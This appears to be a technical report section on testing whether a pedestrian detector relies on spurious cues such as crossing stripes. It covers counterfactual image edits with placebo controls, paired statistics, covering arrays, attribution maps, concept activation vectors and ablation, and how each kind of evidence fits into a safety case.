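The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body funded by car insurers, tested three 2023 car models by driving them toward an adult-sized dummy at 25 mph under different levels of road lighting (*High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*, IIHS, 2025). According to Digital Insurance's *High-visibility clothing may be invisible to AEB systems*, the dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The correct response was the same whatever the dummy wore. Collision Repair Mag reports that the Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, and that neither slowed at all when the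 dummy wore reflective strips. The Subaru Forester avoided a collision in all but one run.

This is strong evidence that clothing affects how the Honda and the Mazda respond, because nobody had to edit an image. But the test covers the whole vehicle, so it can't distinguish a missed detection from a cautious braking rule. Clothing also changes how the person looks, unlike stripes, which change only the surroundings. A few runs can reveal an effect this large, but detecting an effect of half a percentage point takes thousands of pairs, which very few teams could stage.

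Simulation can produce many images that differ only in the cue. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) uses CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to create sets of images that are identical except for the state of one concept, because no existing dataset contains such images for traffic scenes. However, a detector may treat rendered streets differently from real ones. Gairola and colleagues' countermeasure, for example, helped far more on computer-generated scenes than on photographs.

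Image editing starts with a real photograph. The crudest edit is to blank out the background. *Quantifying Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (2024) did this and concluded that a network may have learned to associate vehicles with roads. The caution is appropriate because a detector does not normally receive images with blank areas. *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (2018) instead removed objects and used a neural network to fill the gap with plausible background, which significantly changed the predictions of the models it tested. *LANCE* (2023) also automated the choice of edits, using a language model to vary a description of the photograph and an image generator to change the photograph to match. This can reveal cues that the safety team has not listed, but only if a caption would mention them.

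Current image editors can follow plain instructions such as "remove the car", but they sometimes fail. In *TrafficImag* (2026), GPT Image 2 succeeded in 90.0% of vehicle removals and 76.7% of vehicle insertions on roadside scenes. Insertion is harder because the new vehicle has to match the lane, scale and lighting. Video is harder still, and the best of three video generators carried out 55.0% of its scenarios correctly. For the pedestrian detector, stripes are therefore easier to remove than to add, even though adding them tests the detector on the people who matter most in G3.1.

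### When an edit changes more than the cue

An imperfect edit can mislead a team in two ways. If the editor blurs the person's legs while removing the stripes, the detector may miss the person because of the blur, and the team will attribute the miss to the removal of the stripes. If the editor leaves faint stripes behind, the detector may still use them, and the team will conclude that it does not rely on them. The second error is worse for a safety case because it produces a false pass.

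*SparseWAM* (2026), which tests driving models on 1,600 pairs of images, warns that edits can "fail silently". Two annotators inspected every edited image to check that the editor had fully made the requested change, that the road, the other road users and the viewpoint had not changed, and that the result looked real. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) does part of this checking earlier, using human evaluation to compare removal methods before it builds any pairs.

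Software can do some of the checking. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) marks the region that the edit should affect, then requires enough change inside it and very little outside. *How Many Visual Levers Drive Urban Perception?* (2026) gives a written checklist to an automatic critic, which rejects an edit if the viewpoint has moved or a large object has appeared elsewhere. The checklist allows slight shifts in colour tone, which is sensible for a study of how people perceive a street. But a detector may react to differences that people ignore, as Stojnić and colleagues' work on camera traces suggests.

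Inspection therefore needs a second safeguard, the control edit, which puts an image through the same process without changing the cue. Three kinds are useful for the stripes:

- Re-encoding: The team saves the original in the editor's resolution and file format.
- Identity edit: It asks the editor to change nothing.
- Placebo edit: It has the editor repaint the same area of road, stripes included.

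The placebo edit is the most informative because it carries almost the same risk of damaging the pedestrian's image as the real edit. If detections disappear after the placebo, the editing itself caused the loss.

Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, build the control into their definition of reliance, which they apply to vision-language models, models that answer questions about images:

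$$R = \Pr[\text{wrong answer after the misleading edit}] - \Pr[\text{wrong answer after the control edit}]$$

One study measures reliance on scene context by erasing an object from a photograph, leaving the things that usually accompany it, and asking the model whether the object is there. The control question asks about an unrelated absent object in the same edited photograph, so any general damage from the editing affects the answers to both questions. On two models, placebo edits moved the answers about a tenth as much as erasing the object did.

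If removing the stripes raised the pedestrian detector's miss rate by 0.6 points and the placebo raised it by 0.1, subtracting the placebo's effect would attribute 0.5 points to the stripes. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how well the two edits match. Filling a whole crossing with invented asphalt may damage the image more than repainting existing stripes.

Zlotnikov and colleagues' benchmark includes something close to a control for the effects of cutting and pasting. When they cut out an object and moved it within its own photograph, the detectors kept 94% of their average precision, so the editing did only modest harm by that measure. Replacing backgrounds with a plain colour raised misses by 13% on average, compared with 90 to 227% for natural scenes. The two experiments used different sets of images, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the result depends on the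 new background as well as the one it replaces. A test that replaces stripes with bare asphalt therefore doesn't show how the model would perform with cobblestones or a bus lane.

### Dashcam clips with the hazard removed

Vasileva (2026), in *Same Clip, Different Moment*, makes the most thorough recent use of such controls. The study tested six vision-language models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, as safety monitors on dashcam footage. Each model received 31 frames covering five seconds and had to decide whether to issue a warning. Vasileva made four further versions of each of 207 clips of real accidents: a re-encoded copy, an identity edit, one with the road user who caused the danger recoloured, and one with that road user removed.

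The colour change is the closest parallel to the zebra-crossing test, because a motorcycle is equally dangerous in red and in blue. Half a second before impact, warning rates were nearly the same for the recoloured and re-encoded clips, with differences between −2.9 and +1.0 percentage points. Removing the road user lowered the warning rate by 16 to 62 points compared with recolouring. Recolouring altered 45% of the pixels around the road user and removal altered 44%, so damage from the editor is unlikely to explain the drop. The identity edit altered only 11% and would have been too mild a control.

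The colour result is weaker evidence for a safety case than it looks. With 207 clips, the 95% confidence intervals extend as far as 9 points from zero, so they could not support a limit of half a point. The models' output can also vary between identical queries. When Vasileva repeated queries, agreement on the warning ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A team testing such a model has to measure how often its output changes when the image stays the same. An ordinary detector with fixed settings should not have this problem.

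In an audit of 100 of the removals, two people compared each edited clip with the original without knowing how the models had responded. The road user was gone in 81 clips, and the rest of the scene was intact in only 48 of those. On the 19 failed removals, the effect on warnings disappeared for all six models. Including these failures lowered the measured effect for GPT-6 Astra from 76.5 points to 61.0.

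The same dilution could make G3.2 pass when it should fail. If removing the stripes raises the miss rate by 0.6 points, but a fifth of the edits leave the stripes in place, the measured increase is 0.48 points, which is within the limit.

The auditors agreed in 96 of 100 clips on whether the road user was gone, but in only 71 on whether the rest of the scene was unchanged. A reviewer should therefore trust a claim that the stripes are gone more than a claim that nothing else changed.

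The audit also shows that some models rely on more than the hazard. In the 81 clips where the hazard was successfully removed, Claude Opus 5.5 still warned in 25 and GLM-5.3-Flash in 31. A person who watched the same clips without knowing about the edits agreed with only 3 of Claude's warnings and 2 of GLM's. Some of these warnings were reasonable, because removing a car does not remove the swerve that the camera car made to avoid it.

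### Counting lost and gained detections

Suppose that the pedestrian detector's team has 3,000 independent pairs that passed inspection, with these results:

| | Found without stripes | Missed without stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Found with stripes | 2,910 | 45 |
| Missed with stripes | 15 | 30 |

The miss rate is 1.5% with stripes and 2.5% without them, so removing the stripes causes a net loss of one percentage point. The 2,940 pairs with the same result in both images say nothing about the direction of the effect. McNemar's test therefore uses only the b = 45 lost and c = 15 gained detections:

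$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(45-15)^2}{45+15}=15$$

If losses and gains were equally likely, a value this large would occur about once in 10,000 tests. The stripes, or something else the edit changed, almost certainly affect the detector.

G3.2 concerns the size of the effect, however, and McNemar's statistic does not measure size. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is

$$\frac{b-c}{n}\pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}=1.0\%\pm0.5\%$$

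The interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.5 points, so the team can't claim that the increase is at most 0.5. Pairing the images makes the interval narrower. If the team had photographed 3,000 people on stripes and 3,000 different people without them, the same miss rates would have given a margin of 0.7 points. To support G3.2 with 95% confidence, the team could lose at most eight detections among its 3,000 pairs, assuming it gained none.

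The net change in detections can hide reliance on the cue, just as equal miss rates can. If changing the cue lost 30 detections and gained 30 others, McNemar's statistic would be zero, so the team should report both losses and gains. That result would refute the claim that the model is invariant to the cue, but it may be compatible with the claim that the cue's effect is bounded.

Now suppose that no detection changes in any of the 3,000 pairs. This doesn't prove that the change rate p is zero. If the pairs are independent, the probability of observing no change is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence satisfies

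$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}=\frac{3}{3000}=0.1\%$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A change rate of at most 0.1% also means that removing the stripes raises the miss rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, well inside the limit in G3.2.

The bound applies to the population from which the pairs came, that is, to further pairs that the team would obtain from the same kinds of scene, with the same editor and the same inspection. This population can differ from the ODD in several ways:

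- Inspection removes scenes that are hard to edit. Wet roads with reflections may fail more often than dry ones, so the surviving pairs contain too few of them.
- Frames from one video are not independent. If the 3,000 pairs come from 150 videos and the frames of each video behave alike, the bound is 3/150, or 2%.
- Hard cases may be rare. If only 30 of the pairs show a dim figure at dusk, the bound for such figures is about 10%, and these are the people for whom the stripes matter most.

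Testing many cues weakens the bounds further. With ten cues and 95% confidence for each, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can be as high as 40% if the tests are independent. Raising the confidence for each cue to 99.5% reduces that chance to at most 5%, but the bound from 3,000 pairs without a change rises from 0.1% to 0.18%.

### Coverage and combinations of cues

A test plan should state its coverage, meaning the share of relevant situations for which it has enough valid pairs. For the pedestrian detector, these situations vary along at least three dimensions: the cue, the type of pedestrian and the operating condition. Suppose the team lists ten cues and four types of pedestrian, such as adults, children, wheelchair users and people pushing bicycles. The ODD in C1 includes day and night, each either dry or raining, which gives four operating conditions and 10 × 4 × 4 = 160 cells.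 If the team spreads 3,000 pairs evenly, each cell has about 19, and finding no change in a cell only bounds its change rate at about 15%. A bound of 0.1% in every cell would take 480,000 pairs.

Even tests that covered all of these cells would change only one cue at a time, and a model can use one cue when another is missing. A pedestrian detector may rely on either the stripes or the traffic light at a crossing. Removing just one of them doesn't change the detector's output because the other is still there. The detector therefore passes both tests but misses a person on a road that has neither stripes nor a light.

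The team therefore has to test cues in combination. With three levels for each of the ten cues, such as absent, faint and clear, there are

$$3^{10}=59{,}049$$

combinations. Combinatorial testing avoids running all of them by requiring only that every combination of t cues appears somewhere in the test set. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines t-way coverage as the proportion of valid t-way combinations of values that a set contains. "Valid" excludes impossible cases, such as a green signal where there is no traffic light.

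A covering array is a table of tests that achieves full t-way coverage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explains the idea with five tests for four yes-or-no inputs. With street features as the inputs, it becomes:

| Test | Stripes | Traffic light | Lowered kerb | Bus stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
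| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no, so five tests replace 16. But no test has a bus stop with neither stripes nor a traffic light. A detector that misses people only in that situation would pass, although people often cross the road there to catch a bus.

For ten cues at three levels, Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2010), in *Covering and radius-covering arrays*, tabulate how many tests the smallest array needs. Where mathematicians do not know the exact number, the table gives a range:

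| Combinations covered | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| All pairs of cues | 13–14 |
| All triples | 39–45 |
| All sets of four | 117–159 |
| All sets of five | 324–483 |
| All ten cues together | 59,049 |

*On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) lists 14 as the minimum number of tests that cover all 405 combinations of two cues at particular levels, given ten cues with three levels each. However, any three cues have 27 combinations of levels, and 14 tests can include at most 14 of them. At least 13 combinations therefore stay untested in each of the 120 sets of three cues.

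Engineers accept gaps like these in ordinary software because few faults depend on a combination of many inputs. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which testing combinations of two to four inputs could find more than 90% of failures. Hiess and Kampel (2025), in *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays*, say that most failures involve at most four to six parameters, depending on the application.

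It is doubtful whether these numbers carry over to a neural network. Ordinary software often fails because a few specific conditions lead it into a faulty branch, while a network can add up weak evidence from many sources. If each of the ten cues raises the detector's score slightly, the score for a dim figure may fall below the threshold only when all ten are absent. The array might not include that case. Colbourn and colleagues point out that swapping the levels within a column leaves a covering array valid, so the team can swap levels until one of the existing 14 tests has every cue absent.

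A second difference is that a detector needs more testing per row. One run may be enough for a program that always fails under given conditions, but revealing that a detector misses an extra 1% of people takes many pedestrians. The rows of a covering array also differ in many cues at once, so they are not counterfactual pairs. To get pairs, the team can use each row as a background and change one cue at a time. With ten cues and two other levels for each, this gives 20 comparisons per row, or up to 280 for the whole array. At 3,000 pairs per comparison, that would be 840,000 pairs, so the team has to concentrate on the combinations that seem most dangerous.

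### What a pass supports

If the stripes test goes well, the team could add the following evidence to its argument tree:

- Solution Sn2, under G3.2: In 3,000 independent pairs of daytime images, replacing clear stripes with bare asphalt changed no detection of an adult. Two people approved every pair, and placebo edits changed no detection either.

This supports the claim that, for adults in daytime scenes like these, replacing clear stripes with asphalt changes at most about 0.1% of detections. It supports G3.2 only for that part of the ODD, so the team would need further pairs for children, night and faded stripes. The levels of fading need particular care because the test plan has to divide gradual wear into steps. D'Amour and colleagues' results imply that the team also has to repeat the test after retraining.

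Passing a test for stripes is weak evidence about a model's reliance on other cues. Across 18 vision-language models, Mohammad and Younis found no clear relationship between reliance on scene context and reliance on misleading text in the image (correlation −0.34, 95% confidence interval −0.76 to 0.20). A team therefore can't assume that its result for stripes holds for the other cues on its list, let alone for cues it hasn't listed.

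The claim also depends on the detector responding to an edited street as it would to a real one. There is some evidence for this kind of transfer. Mohammad and Younis measured how strongly models relied on words digitally pasted into images, then compared this with the models' errors on photographs of objects with real handwritten stickers. For nine models not used to design the measure, the rank correlation was 0.93. Reliance on scene context, measured on edited photographs, also predicted which models reported absent objects in unedited ones. These results show that tests on edited images can rank models correctly, but not that an effect of 0.1 points on edited images is also 0.1 points on the road, which G3.2 requires.

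A team can check this on a small scale by combining two of the methods. It films a dummy on removable stripes, takes the stripes away and films the dummy again from the same position. It then edits the stripes out of the first recording and runs the detector on both the edited recording and the second one. If the detector finds the dummy in one and misses it in the other, the edits are not a good substitute for a real road without stripes.

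## What do concept and attribution analyses establish?

Tests that change only the cue can't cover cues that nobody has listed. Explaining the detector's outputs or examining its internal values could reveal some of these, which would help with defeater D1. These methods would also establish the no-cue claim if they showed that the detector finds people only by their bodies. Published results support using them to search for cues, but not to show that there are none.

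### Decodable, used, or the only thing used

Reports on a model's inner workings often run together three findings that support very different claims:

| Finding | What it means for the stripes | How a team could show it |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is decodable | The detector's internal values reveal whether the image contains a crossing | Train a simple classifier on those values |
| The output depends on the concept | Detections change when the stripes, or their internal trace, disappear | Change the concept in the image or inside the model, and compare outputs |
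| The output depends on nothing else | No feature of the scene other than the person affects the output | No known method for a large network |

A toy layer shows the difference. Suppose that one unit, b, measures how much a shape looks like a body, another unit, s, measures stripes, and the detector's score is

$$h = 2b + ws$$

If w = 0, s indicates whether stripes are present, but stripes do not affect the score. If w = 1, stripes raise the score. Neither result rules out a third unit that responds to traffic lights.

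*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) distinguishes the concepts that can be decoded from vision transformers, a common type of image network, from those the model uses. Some concepts are often active together with a class even though the model does not rely on them for that class. Finding a trace of the crossing inside the network therefore does not by itself show that the model relies on it. If a simple classifier fails to find the crossing, the network may still encode it in a more complicated way.

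### Attribution maps and the horse tag

An attribution map scores each pixel or region by its contribution to one output. The saliency maps in Annex G of ISO/PAS 8800 belong to this family. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) computes such a map by starting from the output and working backwards. At each layer it divides a unit's score among the units that fed into it, until it reaches the pixels. The pixel scores R_p add up to the output:

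$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

If the detector scores a person at 4.0, the map might assign 2.5 to the body, 1.0 to the stripes and 0.5 to everything else.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used LRP to compare two accurate classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007 (9,963 photographs). On horse pictures, the LRP map for a neural network highlighted the horse and rider. The map for an older type of classifier highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag giving their source. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's horse score and barely affected the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from car to horse. The researchers used the map to locate a possible spurious cue, and the edits then established that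 the older classifier relied on it.

People can't inspect thousands of maps, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps. It revealed a cue they had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand. The neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the image borders, which was mostly plain blue for these pictures. Changing the padding strongly affected the output. SpRAy can find a cue that nobody suspected, but *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* reports that it has difficulty with complex features and with data in which very few images contradict the cue. A crossing changes shape and position between images, so it is probably harder to find than a tag in a corner.

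Attribution maps are also limited as a way to investigate missed pedestrians. A map explains a score, but Zlotnikov and colleagues found that detectors often proposed no box that fit the object they missed, so there was no score to explain.

### Why a low attribution does not clear a cue

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline, such as a black image. It is linear if each feature gets the attribution it would get alone whenever the model adds up separate functions of its features. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most common methods, have both properties.

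A case with one feature shows the problem. Let s be the contrast of the painted stripes, from 0 for no paint to 1 for fresh paint, and let the baseline be s = 0. Completeness then fixes the attribution at f(s) − f(0). Consider two detectors at s = 0.8, each with a detection threshold of 0.5:

- Detector A scores 0 on bare asphalt, but its score reaches 1 at s = 0.4 and stays there. The attribution is 1, although moderate wear to the paint would change nothing.
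- Detector B scores 0.6 both on bare asphalt and at s = 0.8, but only 0.1 at s = 0.7. The attribution is 0, although slight wear would make it miss the person.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen for any feature of any input, provided that the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for neural networks of reasonable size. Any attribution value is compatible with any behaviour near the input. Suppose a team uses attributions to decide whether the output reacts to a feature. Let sensitivity be the worst-case probability of flagging a model that reacts, and specificity the worst-case probability of clearing one that does not. Then

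$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

which is no better than random guessing.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and attribution methods may work better on trained detectors. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on trained networks, ten for each of several datasets. On the three image datasets, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and three simpler methods all performed close to chance at identifying the pixels that affected the output. The experiment treated single pixels as features, so it is weaker evidence about a crossing, which covers thousands of pixels. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves another impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but also a positive result for methods that score whole groups.

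One baseline, the same image with the stripes removed, makes the attribution useful for G3.2. Integrated Gradients then gives every unchanged pixel a score of zero, and the scores of the changed pixels add up to the difference between the two outputs. But a counterfactual test measures that same difference, and once the team has the edited image, it can compare the outputs directly.

Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend direct queries. They consider a model whose output can't change faster than its input, and ask whether changing a feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. For one feature, n random queries detect this with a probability of at least

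$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\times 0.01}{0.05}\right)^n = 1-0.6^n$$

so five queries give 92%. For ten features together, they need roughly 20,000 queries to exceed 90%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features, which makes direct testing practical for a named cue and hopeless for all the pixels of an image.

### Concept activation vectors

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, replaces pixels with concepts that a person can name. For the stripes, it works as follows:

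1. The team collects photographs of crossings and a set of random photographs. Kim and colleagues sometimes needed only 30 images of a concept.
2. It runs the detector on both sets and records the activations, the internal values at some layer l.
3. It trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector v is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing toward the crossings.
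4. For each pedestrian image x, it calculates how quickly the score h changes as the activations f_l(x) move along v:

$$S(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{h(f_l(x)+\epsilon v)-h(f_l(x))}{\epsilon}=\nabla h(f_l(x))\cdot v$$

5. The TCAV score is the share of pedestrian images for which S(x) is positive.
6. The team repeats the procedure with different random photographs, typically 500 times, and discards the concept if the scores do not differ significantly from 0.5.

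The classifier in step 3 shows that the concept is decodable, while the derivative in step 4 concerns whether the output depends on it.

The TCAV score depends only on the sign of S(x), not its size. In the toy layer, v = (0, 1) and S(x) = w for every image, so the score is 1 whether w is 1 or 0.001. The score therefore can't support a limit of half a percentage point, such as the one in G3.2.

A poor choice of photographs can also cause a false alarm. If the crossing photographs contain people and the random ones do not, the classifier may learn a mixture of people and stripes, such as v = (0.6, 0.8). With w = 0, the derivative is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, and the TCAV score is again 1 although the detector ignores stripes. Repeating the procedure with new random photographs would not help, because they would also lack people. The team should use photographs of empty crossings.

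Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks that could use either a picture or a caption written on it. They trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and varied how often the caption was correct. They measured how much each network relied on the caption by testing its accuracy on pictures without captions. TCAV scores closely matched that reliance for cabs and cucumbers. Fifty people who were shown attribution maps identified the more important cue only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

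### Labelling the parts of a model

TCAV requires the team to name a concept first. Other methods divide the model into parts and then identify what each part represents, so they can reveal concepts that nobody had named.

Concept relevance propagation (CRP) extends LRP to individual neurons. It estimates how much a neuron contributed to an output and which region of the image the neuron responded to. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) builds on CRP. For each neuron, SemanticLens collects the images that activate it most and crops them to the relevant region. A second model, such as CLIP, turns the crops and a list of text labels into vectors. SemanticLens gives the neuron the label whose vector is closest to those of its crops, or no label if none is close enough. CRP then shows which labelled neurons matter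 for a given output.

Dreyer and colleagues audited ResNet50v2, a standard image classifier. For the class "ox", the important neurons included some for horns and fur, but also some for palm trees, carts and Indian people. They then generated pictures that contained these cues but no ox. With only one cue present, the model's ox scores were easy to distinguish from its scores on real ox pictures, with an AUC above 0.98, where 1 means perfect separation. With all three cues, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the model's top five answers for more than half of the pictures. Testing one cue at a time would therefore have underestimated the problem. In an audit of 26 other classes, spurious or background concepts were relevant to every one.

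One neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder deals with this by learning a larger set of features, only a few of which are active for any image. It approximates the activations a of a layer as a sum:

$$a=\sum_k z_k d_k + r$$

Each d_k is a direction in the layer, z_k is the strength of that feature, and r is the part that the features do not reproduce. Dreyer and colleagues note that SemanticLens can also label features of this kind. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces circuits of connected features through a network. For seven image classes with known spurious cues, such as graffiti for freight cars, it consistently found the cue among the three most important circuits.

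Such an inventory cannot show that the detector uses nothing but the person, even if every important feature has a label like "head" or "legs", because the labels summarise only the images that activate a feature most. If 80% of the people in those images stand on stripes, a feature that responds to people on crossings may get the label "person". The remainder r has no label and may contain a cue. Dreyer and colleagues also found that in VGG-16, an older network, many components matched neither the valid nor the spurious concepts on their lists.

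### Removing a concept inside the model

Ablation tests whether the output depends on an internal feature by removing it. With a unit vector v for stripes, the team replaces the activations a with

$$a' = a-(a\cdot v)\,v$$

and runs the remaining layers as usual. Steering does the opposite, by adding a multiple of v to the activations for a person on bare asphalt. In both cases the team counts lost and gained detections, as it would for pairs of edited images. The method needs no image editor, so it can't blur anyone's legs, and it also works for cues that are hard to edit, such as the traces of a particular camera.

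In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) combined ablation with an automatic search. They divided a network's activations into about ten concepts per class. For each misclassified image, they calculated which concepts a small step toward the correct answer would switch on or off. For example, if a network recognises waterbirds partly by water and misclassifies a waterbird on land, the step tends to add the water concept. The search needs misclassified images but no labels for the cue.

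On Waterbirds, the search recovered the known cue, the background. Suppressing the top-ranked concepts raised accuracy in the worst group by up to 17.9 percentage points. On CelebA, the hair-colour dataset in which gender is the known cue, the gain was up to 10.4 points. However, the concepts flagged on CelebA correlated only weakly with gender (0.16 on average, compared with 0.12 for the other concepts). The output clearly depended on the flagged concepts, but exactly what they represented was not known.

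An ablation that changes nothing is much weaker evidence. Dreyer and colleagues examined a melanoma (skin cancer) classifier that relied on red skin, plasters and rulers. They removed the 40 neurons with these labels from a layer of 512. Accuracy on clean images improved slightly, but adding a red tint to images without melanoma still reduced accuracy on them by more than 20%, so the cue had evidently also reached the output through other neurons. The classifier became much less sensitive only after retraining on images with randomly added artefacts. Similarly, if ablating the "stripes" feature changes no detection, the pedestrian detector could still use stripes through other neurons, so the team has to confirm the result on edited images.

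Ablation can also wrongly suggest that the model relies on a cue, because it may damage the representation of the person or create activations that no real image would produce. Removing a random direction with a similarly large effect on the activations would be a useful control, like the placebo edit for images.

*Aligned Training* (2026) describes a common benchmark for language models, in which researchers switch off the features that encode a spurious cue and measure whether a classifier improves on balanced data. Such a removal test can evaluate a method only if the model relies on the cue. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) reports trying a version for vision on Waterbirds but dropping it because the three models used did not seem to have picked up the correlation.

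*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) proposes a standard that suits a safety case: a claim about a model's internals should identify a stable causal unit, predict the effect of intervening on it, and state what counts as success or failure. To test whether the detector relies on the stripes, the team could write down in advance which feature it will remove and how many more pedestrians it expects the detector to miss.

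### Looking for a cue that nobody suspects

Detecting unknown spurious cues is the task that matters for D1, and it is also the hardest one for these methods. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted three cues in X-rays and dog pictures: a hospital tag, vertical stripes and a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on a cue if adding the cue to other images moved more than 85% of them into the class linked with it. In their normal models, this figure was below 10% for every cue.

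When they knew which cue to look for, attribution maps did highlight the tag. But the maps also highlighted it in models that did not use it. Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely each map resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. The results for dog breeds were:

| Attribution method | Models that rely on the tag | Models that do not |
|---|---|---|
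| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

With differences this small, a reviewer could learn almost nothing from a highlighted crossing about whether the detector relies on it. TCAV gave fewer false alarms, and when the researchers tested for the cues directly, it detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they tested only other concepts, the results looked similar for models that relied on a spurious cue and for normal models.

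Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to recommend a model for use. For models that relied on a planted cue, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with an explanation but no warning about possible cues. The explanations therefore raised some doubt but did not lead people to reject the model. Among people who knew what to look for, only those shown TCAV results gave a lower median rating, 2.

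Despite this evidence, a search for unlisted cues may still find them. In one experiment, the analyst sees only images without the cue, whereas the pedestrian detector's team would have thousands of images with stripes. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the unsuspected padding by grouping maps instead of reading them one at a time. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a direct reply to Adebayo and colleagues, argues that some explanations may detect unknown cues and proposes a measure for comparing how well different methods do this.

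### How often current searches succeed

One recent result concerns the running example. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) describes an AI agent that investigates a vision model from outside. The agent proposes a cue, generates or edits images to test it, and revises its explanation if new images contradict it. It reported that YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

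The report supports crosswalks as a strong candidate cue for YOLOv8, but it doesn't support a number like the one in G3.2. To check its explanations, the agent compares scores on generated images with and without the proposed cue, but these images also differ in other ways. Li and colleagues say they aim to reveal such dependencies, and they leave users to judge the harm.

Li and colleagues tested the agent on 130 models they had built with a planted dependence on features such as colour, material or background. When GPT-4 compared the agent's descriptions of strong dependencies with those from three simpler methods, it preferred the agent's in about 60% of cases, where 50% would mean no difference. Ten more models had two planted cues each. The agent found both cues in 80% of cases for the five models that needed both, but in only 20% for the five that needed just one of the two, probably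 because it stopped after finding one. A pedestrian detector that uses either stripes or traffic lights would belong to this harder group.

*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) reports its results in a form that a safety case could adopt. It planted five cues in sound recordings and checked which ones the classifiers had learned. They had learned four, and the method clearly identified three of these. It described the fourth, wind, too vaguely as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms for models without a shortcut. With so few cues, however, finding three of four shows with 95% confidence only that the detection rate is above about 25%.

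How well these analyses work also depends on the type of cue. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) compared methods for removing planted artefacts from training data. Four existing attribution methods did especially badly when the artefact was a horizontal or dotted pattern spread over the input. *SpurLens* needs a large and varied collection of photographs in which each cue appears often, so it could easily miss a cue that occurs on only a few streets.

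### How to enter a search in the safety case

A concept analysis should enter the argument tree as a search for defeaters. If it finds a candidate cue, the team tests it on edited images and, if the detector relies on the cue, adds it to the list with its own limit. If it finds nothing, how much evidence this provides depends on how often the same search finds cues known to be present.

The team can measure this on copies of its own detector:

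1. It fine-tunes 30 copies on data with one planted cue each, such as a small mark, a faint pattern, a colour tint or a pair of cues that can replace each other.
2. It confirms with counterfactual tests that each copy relies on its cue, and replaces any copy that does not.
3. It adds ten copies without a planted cue, to measure false alarms.
4. Analysts who do not know which copy is which carry out the full search on all 40.

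Li and colleagues avoided retraining the detector by attaching a second model that lowers the score when the cue is missing. This takes less computation, but it suits only searches that examine the system's inputs and outputs, because the detector's internals do not reflect the cue.

With invented results, the entry could read:

- Solution Sn3, in response to D1: A search of the current detector proposed 12 candidate cues. Counterfactual tests confirmed two, which the team has added to its list. The same search found 27 of 30 planted cues and raised one false alarm on ten clean copies.

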